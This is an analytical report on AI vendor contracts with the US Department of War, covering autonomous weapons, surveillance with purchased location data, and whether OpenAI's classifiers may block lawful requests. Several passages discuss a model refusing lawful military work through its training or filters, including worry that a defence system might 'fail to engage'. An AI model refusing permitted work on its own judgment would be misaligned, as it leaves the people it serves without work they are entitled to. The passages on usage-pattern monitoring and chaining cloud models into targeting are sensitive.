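OpenAI argues that limiting where its models run is itself a safeguard. Its agreement with the department covers only cloud deployment, which the company says "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". OpenAI doesn't explain why, but presumably the reason is that a drone that has to react in a fraction of a second can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre, and an enemy may jam its radio link, so the model steering it has to run on board.

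That is a good argument about drones that must operate without a link, which are likely to matter in any war where both sides use jamming. It doesn't cover every fully autonomous weapon, because in this dispute the term means a weapon that selects and engages targets without human involvement, and the selection can happen somewhere other than on the weapon.

Suppose a language model in the cloud searches aerial images for missile launchers and sends their coordinates to a program that fires missiles at them. Each missile needs only enough software to reach its coordinates. If no person reviews the coordinates first, software has chosen the targets and started the attack, even though the language model runs only in a data centre. A ten-second delay would make no difference against a parked launcher. A drone with a working radio link could also send its pictures to the cloud and wait for instructions.

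A cloud model could also do its part hours before an attack, by ranking targets, assigning weapons to them and planning routes. In February 2026, Anthropic said that defence and national security agencies were already using Claude for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, and operational planning. None of this work amounts to an autonomous weapon as long as people decide what to do with the results. But removing the person who approves the plan could be enough to turn a planning tool into an autonomous weapon, and that requires no edge deployment.

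The wording of OpenAI's contract fits this objection. Under the contract, the department will not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If a cloud model could never direct such a weapon, the clause would be unnecessary. The clause suggests that OpenAI's lawyers weren't relying on server location alone, though it doesn't prove they expected the problem, because contracts often guard against unlikely events.

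OpenAI's best reply is that it relies on more than location. The same document cites its safety stack, the contract, existing law and the cleared employees who work with the department. Cloud deployment helps those safeguards because the company can update its classifiers and may be able to examine patterns of use, neither of which it could do on a drone. For example, image requests arriving every second, day and night, with coordinates returned in a fixed format, would suggest that software was using the answers directly.

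That sign would be weak evidence of a weapon, since a system that watches for forest fires or counts ships in a harbour could produce the same traffic. OpenAI's engineers could ask where the coordinates go and whether an officer reviews them, but they would probably have to rely on the department's answers.

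## Who decides whether a government use is lawful

When a vendor asks whether a government use of its model is legal, the answer comes from executive branch lawyers. An agency that wants to use a model in a new way normally asks its own lawyers first. At the Department of War, these lawyers answer to a general counsel whom the president appoints. They check the plan against statutes, presidential orders and the department's own directives, and most questions go no further. Harder questions may go to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. An executive order that President Trump signed in February 2025 bars federal employees from presenting a reading of the law as the government's position if it contradicts the president's or the attorney general's.

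A judge takes part in this decision only when a statute requires it, and the vendor has no part in it. The government's lawyers can also be wrong. In 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that harsh CIA interrogation methods were not torture. The Justice Department withdrew the main opinion two years later, but until then the government treated interrogators who followed it as acting lawfully.

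A vendor that wants to check the lawyers' work may not have the facts, because the names of the people an agency is investigating and the mission it is carrying out may be classified. Even vendor staff with security clearances see only what the department decides they need.

A vendor's questions about how its model was used can also cause trouble. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that an Anthropic employee asked Palantir, a defence software contractor, about Claude's role in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon, though Anthropic denied expressing concern. Under Secretary Emil Michael later listed a question about an operation among his reasons for calling the company a security risk, and he probably meant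 this one.

### Three meanings of "lawful"

In a contract, "lawful" can mean what the Constitution and statutes allow, which the department can't change by itself. It can also mean what department policy allows. Policy often forbids things the law permits, but the department can rewrite it. In practice, "lawful" means what the government says the law and its policies allow, because an agency acts on its own lawyers' reading until a court overrules it.

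A court can reject the government's reading of a law years after the government starts acting on it. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a section of the Patriot Act, with approval from a secret court that heard only the government's side. The public learned of the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled, in a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, that the statute had never authorised it. If a vendor with the right clearances had asked in 2010 whether the programme was lawful, the NSA's lawyers could have shown it a court order approving the collection.

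OpenAI's agreement with the department refers to both laws and policies. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) that nothing in the published terms would stop the department from changing those policies later. OpenAI says its contract locks in the laws and policies in force when it signed. Even if it does, the government can later interpret them differently. Tillipman points out that any agreement today on what the Fourth Amendment requires lasts only until the government's interpretation shifts.

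### Location data bought from a broker

Suppose the agency now buys phone location records, which the analyst's existing purchased file does not contain. The broker got them from weather apps, games and advertising companies, and each row gives a phone's advertising identifier, a time and a position, but no name. The analyst asks the model to work out where each phone is at night, match those addresses to names in the agency's other files, and list everyone who attended a series of protests outside a naval base. The stated purpose is to find out whether a foreign intelligence service is behind the protests. The model would probably write a program to do the matching and then summarise what it found about each person.

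The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to conduct a search. For decades, courts held that people lose this protection for information they give to a company, a rule called the third-party doctrine. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that police conduct a search when they get days of a suspect's location records from a phone company. In June 2026, the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, where police had obtained location data from Google. According to ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), the Court found that a search had occurred even though the police had asked for only two hours of data.

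Neither case involved a purchase. The government argues that an agency isn't searching anybody when it buys data that a broker willingly sells to anyone. The department's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Senator Ron Wyden's office in a January 2021 memo that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it buys. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic, cites that memo and argues that intelligence agencies read the Constitution too narrowly.

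*Chatrie* strengthens the argument that the government needs a warrant to buy location data. Paul, Weiss, a law firm, quotes the Court as finding a "reasonable expectation of privacy in his cell-phone location information". If people have that expectation about the information itself, it is hard to see why the government could avoid the warrant requirement by paying. But a court could rule either way, because phone users often agree to share their location with an app and the government doesn't force the broker to hand anything over.

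It is also unclear whether the model's work counts as a search. The Fourth Amendment mostly limits how the government gets information, and the agency already has this file. But in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that Baltimore police conducted a search when they used stored aerial images of the city, because the images let them deduce things from people's movements over time. That reasoning fits the analyst's request rather well, but the ruling binds only the courts in one region and concerned images made for the police.

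The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) requires a court order for much "electronic surveillance" inside the United States, which it defines roughly as intercepting communications or using a device to monitor people. Buying data that someone else has already collected doesn't obviously fit that definition. Another statute limits when phone and internet companies can give customer records to the government, but it generally doesn't cover a broker that got its data from an app. The ACLU and CDT want stricter rules, but they accept that no statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

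Intelligence agencies also follow Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. It lets them collect certain kinds of information about Americans, including publicly available information, under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The department's procedures, in a 2016 manual, count information as publicly available if the public can buy it. Officials must consider whether the volume and sensitivity of the data warrant higher approval, and they may not collect information solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. That ban probably wouldn't apply in the protest case, because the agency also has a foreign intelligence purpose. A president can amend the order, and the department can rewrite the manual if the attorney general agrees.

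In January 2022 a panel of expert advisers reported on these purchases to the Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) coordinates the intelligence agencies. ODNI released part of the report in June 2023. According to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023), the panel found that agencies were buying more and more data, including location data, but didn't know how much they had or what they were doing with it. The agencies also had no common position on what *Carpenter* required. CBS News quotes the panel's warning that even well-controlled purchases could increase the government's power over private life to levels that "may exceed our constitutional traditions". The panel recommended better rules rather than an end to the purchases.

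ODNI (2024) later acknowledged that data which seems harmless on its own can raise serious privacy concerns once there is enough of it and analysis tools improve. The analyst's request is an example.

A user on X asked Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's contract would let the Pentagon get or analyse commercially available data at scale. "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this," she replied. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* called that false, citing the declassified report, which covers purchases by the Department of Defense, and a 2021 New York Times story about the DIA buying Americans' location data without a warrant. The Pentagon had told Wyden that the DIA's lawyers approved the practice. Wyden told The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought and analysed such data for years.

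The Intercept is right about the question Mulligan was asked. An OpenAI spokesperson made a narrower and more defensible claim to Axios, that the military can use publicly available information only for authorised national security missions, not for ordinary domestic law enforcement. But the agency in the example has, or at least says it has, such a mission.

Even a contractual ban on "surveillance" might not cover the request. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he doubted the Pentagon would use that word for building dossiers on citizens from commercial and federal databases. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) Nolan explains that military operations generally come under Title 10 of the US Code and intelligence work under Title 50, but the DIA does both. A contract that excluded Title 50 work could therefore still allow the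 same analysis as support for a military operation.

The agency could therefore reasonably argue to the vendor that the protest analysis is lawful. No statute clearly forbids the analysis, and department policy would probably allow it with the right approvals. The department's top intelligence official also wrote to Wyden in 2023 that he knew of no law requiring a court order for data that anyone can buy. Although a judge might disagree after *Chatrie*, the agency doesn't have to ask for a ruling.

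### Autonomous weapons

No federal statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The laws of war apply to them, including the ban on targeting civilians, but the main American rule on human control is a Defense Department policy, DoD Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. It permits weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further operator intervention, if the weapons pass testing and senior officials approve them before development and again before use in the field. A commander might exercise the required judgment by deciding where and when to activate the weapon, and against what kind of target. The directive doesn't say how much judgment is "appropriate" in a given case.

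Some defensive systems don't need the senior review, including supervised ones that protect a crewed ship or a base from a missile barrage. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The department has to notify Congress if it changes the directive, but it doesn't need Congress's consent.

A weapon could satisfy the directive and still cross Anthropic's red line on lethal autonomous warfare. If the department repealed the directive, using a weapon that had skipped senior review could be a "lawful use", unless the contract separately made the old policy binding.

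### The proposal to call for exceptions

Michael objected that Anthropic's limits could force officers to ask permission in the middle of an attack. He told Pirate Wires that when he described hundreds of drones descending on American troops, Anthropic agreed to an exception that would let an AI-assisted laser shoot them down. He then described a barrage of hypersonic missiles, with 90 seconds to act. By his account, the company said this might be an exception too, "but just call me every time something happens".

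Michael's court declaration dates the meeting to December 4, 2025, but an unnamed defence official who described a similar exchange over a nuclear missile to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) placed it in January. Anthropic's spokesman told Albergotti that the story was "patently false" and that every draft of the company's contract language had allowed missile defence. Michael's account partly supports Anthropic, since it says the company granted the drone exception in advance.

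The US District Court for the Northern District of California, which had three months of the two sides' emails and draft contract language, saw the proposal as an offer to relax the usage policy rather than an attempt to control operations.

An officer with 90 seconds to act can't wait for a company to answer the phone. As a Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Writing the exceptions into the contract would make the call unnecessary, but both sides would then have to anticipate every emergency. They couldn't do that for Golden Dome, a planned missile defence programme that would put weapons in space, because nobody can list every attack such a system might face. Michael also complained about having to anticipate emergencies and, according to SecurityWeek, said the dispute followed a debate over Golden Dome.

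A missed call may not have stopped anything. Claude Gov had no filter that could block a request, so an officer who used it without an exception would have broken the usage policy but probably still got an answer. The main risk was that the model would refuse because of its training.

According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority at the federal appeals court in Washington thought Anthropic was willing and able to enforce its contract limits through training, so the Department of War could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". The majority also wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) that a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation had left the department unsure how the model would perform.

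### How a disagreement would be settled

Suppose the vendor thinks the protest analysis is illegal and the agency's lawyers disagree. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary federal contract, the vendor typically has to keep performing while it pursues a claim, and usually gets money if it wins. An "other transaction" agreement like Anthropic's 2025 award may set different terms. If the model reaches the agency through a contractor, the vendor's rights may be in a separate commercial contract with that contractor.

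The vendor could end the contract instead, but by then the agency may already have its list of protesters. The vendor may also be unable to withdraw. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

The protesters on the list have the most at stake, but they would have to find out about it before they could challenge it in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was intercepting their communications or was about to. Okello Chatrie could challenge the search of his location data because prosecutors had used the data against him in a robbery case. The Supreme Court ruled seven years after the robbery. Intelligence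 analysis seldom leads to a trial, so most of the protesters would never have that chance.

Secrecy can end a case even when the plaintiff has evidence. In 2021 an appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by the Wikimedia Foundation over NSA surveillance because the government couldn't defend itself without revealing state secrets. *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) concerned a dispute between the government and its contractors over a cancelled stealth aircraft. The Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from judging a contractor's defence, neither side can recover money and the court leaves them where they were when they went to court. If courts treated a dispute over secret surveillance the same way, they would probably leave the existing situation in place, whichever side it favoured.

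Anthropic's own lawsuits moved quickly by comparison. In California, the company sued on March 9, 2026, won a temporary order on March 26 and won most of its claims on August 27. In the other case, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the matter, and ruled against the company on September 25. In the April decision, the judges gave less weight to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" than to the danger of courts managing how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither court had to decide whether the uses Anthropic objected to were lawful, because both cases concerned how the government had treated the company.

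Who bears the delay depends on whether anything blocks the use before a court rules. If nothing does, the agency carries on, and the protesters' names could be in government files for years before a judge considers the question. If the vendor's filter blocks the request, the agency has to wait, even though the filter can't assess whether the agency's lawyers are right. An investigation of protests could probably be delayed a few weeks, but missile defence could not. An agency in a hurry would probably move the work to another vendor's model long before any court ruled.

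## OpenAI's agreement: vendor control of safeguards and "all lawful purposes"

OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War is the closest match to the analyst's case among contracts whose terms are partly known. OpenAI agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes" but runs the classifiers itself, so the contract determines whether it must lift a block on a lawful request.

Only parts of that contract are public. OpenAI published two paragraphs of it on February 28, 2026 and two more clauses on March 2. Most other public information about the deal comes from OpenAI's own description, which is often more reassuring than the clauses.

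| Subject | Contract text OpenAI has published | OpenAI's description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted uses | All lawful purposes, consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols | The same |
| Autonomous weapons | The system won't "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No directing of autonomous weapons |
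| High-stakes decisions | The system won't take over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws", including deliberate tracking with purchased data | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Safeguards | None | OpenAI has "full discretion" over its safety stack, and runs and updates the classifiers |
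| OpenAI's staff | None | Cleared engineers and safety researchers are "in the loop" |
| Intelligence agencies | None | Agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement |
| Breach by the department | None | OpenAI could terminate |
| Later changes in the law | One policy cited with its date | Current laws and policies keep applying |

The published text does not mention classifiers. The closest language is the general clause's reference to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which more likely means the department's own procedures than OpenAI's safety stack. The phrase directly follows "operational requirements", which are the military's, and a classifier that OpenAI retrained last week would be hard to describe as well established. If the protocols do include the safety stack, then a request it blocks was never a permitted use, and the block does not conflict with the agreement.

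The clause on staff is partly public because The Intercept obtained a version of the contract dated February 27. According to The Intercept, OpenAI's engineers will work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and help government employees set up and use the system. This support role would put them near enough to the work that they might notice a problem, but it wouldn't by itself let them stop it.

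### The March 2 additions

The February text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. thezvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who asked about slightly constrained monitoring of private information and unconstrained monitoring of public information, both of which the text seemed to allow. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, some users boycotted ChatGPT, and Altman announced new language within days. Tillipman reports that he later admitted the original deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

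The new language bars intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". It adds that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal information bought from companies. The analyst's request to map Americans' contacts from purchased records appears to fall under this prohibition.

The agency's lawyers could reply that the analyst is looking for a foreign spy network, so any surveillance of Americans is a by-product and not intentional. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" could be used this way, because the published text doesn't define domestic surveillance and compliance may depend on how the agency describes the task. The lawyers could also argue that analysing records the agency already has isn't "tracking" or "monitoring", or that the opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", mean the clause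 bans only surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman thinks the agreement's structure supports a reading like this last one, because its limits generally refer to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets.

The clause's words about purchased data are a good answer to that last argument. Buying such data is mostly lawful, so those words would do almost nothing if the clause banned only illegal surveillance. Courts usually prefer a reading that gives every part of a contract some effect. The clause also records the department's understanding, which would make it awkward for the department to claim later that it had meant something else. The March 2 language probably forbids some lawful surveillance, but a vendor wouldn't want to depend on winning that argument after the analysis was finished.

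If so, it is odd that the department agreed, because days earlier it had refused to give Anthropic an explicit ban on the bulk collection of such data. The department may have thought the qualifiers left it enough freedom, or it may have trusted OpenAI not to insist on the restriction. It may also have expected the intelligence agencies, which have the most use for such data, to work under a different agreement.

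OpenAI says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services under this contract. That exclusion could be temporary, because Altman said such use would need "a follow-on modification" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which the two sides could sign at any time. The exclusion also covers only intelligence agencies, not all intelligence work, so an analyst on a military command's intelligence staff could presumably use OpenAI's models without any new agreement. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that OpenAI had a separate $3.5 million training contract with U.S. Cyber Command when it made its statement about the exclusion. That statement was not false, because Cyber Command is a military command and not an intelligence agency, although the same officer usually leads both it and the NSA.

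### If OpenAI may block any request

OpenAI's description supports this reading more directly than any other. The company claims "full discretion", says it won't deploy without safety guardrails, and says it is unwilling to remove key safeguards "to enhance performance on national security work". That covers the difficult case, where a safeguard makes the model worse at something lawful.

Altman told his staff much the same before he announced the deal. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reported that he said the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack and would not force the company to make the model comply if it refused a task. OpenAI would also decide which models to deploy and where. Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* describes Altman repeating at a later staff meeting that agencies couldn't force the model to do a task it had refused.

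Procurement law allows such a deal. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a vendor's power to restrict government use depends on how the government buys the product and what the two sides negotiate. Tillipman (2026) argues that OpenAI's control of its servers and safeguards may constrain the department more than the written limits Anthropic wanted. Similarly, thezvi argues that in an emergency Claude would have answered and left any breach of contract for later, while ChatGPT might refuse on the spot. If they are right, OpenAI's safeguards could interrupt an operation in a way that the limits the department rejected could not.

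But these are mostly one party's descriptions of a contract that two parties signed. Jeremy Lewin, a senior administration official, wrote that the contract includes "certain mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms". Mutual agreement is different from full discretion. It could mean that the department approved a particular set of safeguards and that OpenAI needs its consent to add a stricter one. (The two accounts are compatible if what the department agreed to was that OpenAI would decide.)

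The unpublished text would establish this reading only if it gave OpenAI the power to set and change its safeguards and provided that this power prevails over "all lawful purposes" when the two conflict. A clause that only lets OpenAI "maintain a safety stack" would not settle the analyst's case.

### If OpenAI may block only what the contract forbids

OpenAI usually describes its classifiers as a way to enforce its red lines. On its February page, it presents them as a way to "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". In a letter to Amnesty International in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its guardrails would refuse, limit or redirect requests that would facilitate "prohibited activity", and that it would "work with the Department to remediate" any violation it found. Neither statement suggests that OpenAI plans to block work the contract permits.

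The letter, written ten weeks after the deal, uses the future tense for the guardrails. In early March, Nolan had also described the technical enforcement as something OpenAI "plans to build". The classifiers may not have existed when the two sides signed, which would have made it harder to agree on exactly what the classifiers could block.

A classifier that enforced only the contract would rarely block anything lawful. The weapons clause applies only where law or policy already requires human control, and the ban on domestic law enforcement exempts whatever the law allows. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, publicly described the February clauses as "all lawful use" followed by window dressing. The main exception is the March 2 clause on purchased data, under which OpenAI could block the analyst's request as a breach of contract even if the agency's lawyers were right that it was lawful.

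OpenAI's red lines are also broader than the contract clauses meant to implement them. The red line "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" has no exception for weapons that department policy allows to select their own targets. A classifier trained on that red line would block some uses that the contract permits. A classifier trained on the contract's wording would need information about whether policy required human control in each case, which the text of a request seldom includes.

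The company narrowed this gap in July with a statement of principles that covers its existing work with the department. Under these principles, OpenAI doesn't support systems that choose and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". The principles also state that human judgment doesn't require a person to decide on every action. A weapon that satisfied DoD Directive 3000.09 might well meet this standard too. The surveillance principle mainly rules out domestic monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained" and a few specific abuses, such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights. An analyst with written approval and a defined purpose could argue that the monitoring was both authorized and constrained.

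OpenAI says in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that the contractual restrictions are "consistent with" these principles. They are consistent in the sense that a use can violate either the contract or the principles without violating the other, and OpenAI can object in either case. But in the principles, OpenAI also describes itself as the wrong institution to oversee government use, and lists misuse classifiers as one of several possible supplements to government oversight "where the risk warrants". This gives classifiers a smaller role than OpenAI gave them in February.

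The contract would limit OpenAI in this way only if the missing text tied OpenAI's safeguards to the listed restrictions, for example by allowing only those "necessary to enforce this agreement". The text would also need a procedure for false alarms, because even a classifier aimed only at forbidden uses would sometimes block permitted ones.

### If blocking a lawful use breaches the contract

Even if OpenAI has complete technical control of its classifiers, it might still have an obligation to the department when they block lawful work. The department would rely on the general clause, under which it "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", and argue that it can't use the system for a lawful purpose that the classifiers block.

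On its face, though, the clause only gives permission. A duty to answer requests would more naturally appear in a performance standard, an acceptance test or a definition of the model OpenAI has to deliver. Without such a term, the department could still invoke the duty of good faith that American law implies in contracts, which prevents a party from destroying the benefit the other side reasonably expected. That argument would be weak if OpenAI wrongly blocked a few requests and stronger if it blocked a whole category of lawful intelligence work. OpenAI would reply that the department knew about the safety stack when it signed.

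Altman's statements to staff suggest that he thinks the government can influence the safeguards. According to Tillipman, he said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. A company with an undisputed contractual right to block requests could keep blocking them even if the government objected, though it might lose the government as a customer.

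The consequences of a breach would depend on the type of contract. HigherGov lists OpenAI's 2025 award as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, and The Intercept's records show later versions as amendments to it. If the classified deployment belongs to the same agreement, any dispute would follow whatever procedure the parties wrote into it. OpenAI hasn't published that procedure. The company has mentioned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and department officials, but describes the group as a forum for dialogue.

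The unpublished text would support the department if it set a maximum refusal rate or required OpenAI to correct any safeguard that blocked lawful work. Without that text, the most plausible account is that OpenAI has broad control over the safeguards, intends to use that control mainly to enforce its red lines, and would come under pressure if it went much further. It is unknown whether that pressure would include a valid legal claim.

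### Does the contract fix the law as it stood?

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the department must keep following those rules even if it later changes them. If that is right, the contract could eventually forbid something lawful. For example, if the department abolished senior review for autonomous weapons, a weapon that had skipped the review could be lawful, but OpenAI could still treat it as prohibited and block it.

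The published text supports this claim only weakly. The weapons paragraph cites Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to whatever law, regulation or policy "requires" and gives no date. The department could therefore argue that it must keep testing weapons to the 2023 standard but may change its policy on human control.

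The surveillance clauses name statutes such as the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Congress has amended both laws many times. The years are part of the laws' names, so they don't show which version the parties meant.

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) compares OpenAI's claim with 150 years of Supreme Court decisions and the leading American treatise on contracts, and concludes that the claim appears to be wrong. Astral Codex Ten quotes Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, as saying that the company "intended" the lawful-use phrase to mean the law at the time of signing. The post replies that contracts don't usually work that way. One side's private intention counts for little if the words don't express it and the other side didn't share it.

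Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the claim by arguing that citing a law in a contract preserves the law's current language, and he suggested that critics ask a chatbot. thezvi asked ChatGPT, and its answer contradicted Kwon on everything except possibly the dated directive. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence either way, but Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, also read the published text as letting later changes in the law apply.

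The government can still make such a promise. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking agreements with savings banks after Congress changed the accounting rules that regulators had promised them. The banks could claim damages but didn't get the old rules back. Their agreements had specifically addressed the accounting treatment. An equivalent clause for OpenAI would require compliance with the listed rules "as in effect on February 27, 2026, regardless of later amendment". The unpublished text may contain such a clause, although thezvi infers from Kwon's reliance on the published words that it doesn't.

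Even if the freeze worked perfectly, it would do little for the people in the analyst's file, because it would preserve the gap in current law that worried Anthropic. The March 2 ban matters much more for them.

### How much depends on trust

In March, The Intercept complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract and was in effect asking the public to trust Altman, Trump and Hegseth. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon partly agreed, writing that no red line or guardrail can protect a company from a customer with its own secret courts and full secrecy about where its data came from, and that "every deal you make here is a trust relationship". Secrecy about the data's source is a particular problem for the March 2 clause, because a classifier given a table of names and dates may be unable to determine whether the agency bought it.

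Amodei criticized the March revisions more harshly, calling them "safety theater" in an internal memo, according to the certification company AI CERTs. He leads OpenAI's main rival and had just lost his own negotiations, so his criticism isn't independent evidence. His criticism also applies more to the contract wording than to the technical safeguards. Claude Gov had no filter that could block a request, whereas OpenAI says it will run classifiers that can. OpenAI hasn't published a test of how well these classifiers detect surveillance, so it's unclear whether they work.

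Mulligan's main reply was that critics "cannot have it both ways". She argued that if the government can't be trusted to interpret laws and contracts correctly, Anthropic's contractual limits wouldn't have worked either. This is a fair point about a department that is willing to break its promises, but the more common problem is probably a department that prefers to stay within the wording. Such a department can get around a clause that refers to the law just by having its lawyers adopt a convenient interpretation, whereas it would have to break a ban on a named activity or misdescribe what it is doing.

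Boaz Barak, another OpenAI researcher, defended the agreement as no weaker than Anthropic's original contract and stronger in several ways. But he thought that neither was good enough and that Congress should legislate. Altman, who had already admitted that a dispute over legality was a risk, suggested in a post quoted by Axios that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did".

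It is also unclear what OpenAI could do after a classifier found a serious violation. The policy commentator Dave Kasten asked whether the company would tell the department's inspector general, Congress or the press, given that the evidence would be classified. OpenAI's letter to Amnesty mentions only the department.

OpenAI's last resort is to terminate the agreement, which it says it could do "as with any contract". Lawrence Chan of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, disputed this. He is right about ordinary federal contracts, but an "other transaction" agreement could give OpenAI the right to terminate if its terms included one.

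### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026 The Intercept published contract records that complicated OpenAI's account. Its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that a version of the contract labelled P00003 required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Both sides signed a separate document on February 6 indicating that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

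The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and the government had not marked any of the documents as drafts. When The Intercept asked whether the document was the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no definite date.

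OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had never agreed to contract language requiring minimal refusal rates. He said the Pentagon proposed the phrase and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon's spokesperson said the phrase doesn't appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which doesn't rule out an earlier contract that contained it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested a mix-up over drafts and promised a full explanation, but then stopped answering The Intercept's questions.

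OpenAI may well be telling the truth. Agencies sometimes release the wrong documents, and the February 6 signature could belong to a different text with the same label. But the lawyer's first answer was specific. Releasing the correct version would be the quickest way to settle the matter. Even if OpenAI is right, the document shows that the department wanted the contract to require the vendor to deliver a model that rarely refuses.

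Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant little or no safeguards. The phrase could also mean only that OpenAI planned to reduce refusals of classified work, as Anthropic had with Claude Gov. The definition covers the models but not the separate classifiers, so OpenAI could in principle deliver a compliant model and put a strict filter in front of it. The department would surely object that a request blocked by a filter is still refused. If the clause were in the final contract, it would be the best evidence so far that blocking lawful work could put OpenAI in breach, although "minimal" would be hard to enforce without a number.

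The February 27 version has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. It also blacked out a whole section titled "System Oversight", which might contain OpenAI's right to run classifiers, the department's right to approve them, or rules for resolving disputes between them. The Intercept found no such section in the papers released for Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so those may contain one.

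Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI appears to have published the corrected document by early December. On November 26, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still based its account of the contract's limits on OpenAI's July statement.

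## Contract terms that require filter changes or forbid refusals

OpenAI's published terms don't settle whether it must lift a block on a lawful request. Two other texts from spring 2026 come much closer, and both favour the government. Google reportedly agreed to help change its filters when the government asks. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for other federal agencies, proposed a clause that would have forbidden many refusals, but dropped the ban three months later.

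### Google's classified agreement

In late April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Google had signed an agreement letting the Department of War use its AI models for "any lawful government purpose". The full terms are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026), so the public account comes from press reports and anonymous sources. Reuters could not verify The Information's report. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source who confirmed the "all lawful use" language, but relies on The Information for the part about filters.

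That part requires Google to help adjust its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request. If a filter on Google's servers blocked the analyst's request to map Americans' contacts, the agency's engineers still couldn't change it themselves, but the agency could ask Google to let such requests through, and Google would have promised to comply. OpenAI, by contrast, claims "full discretion" over its safeguards.

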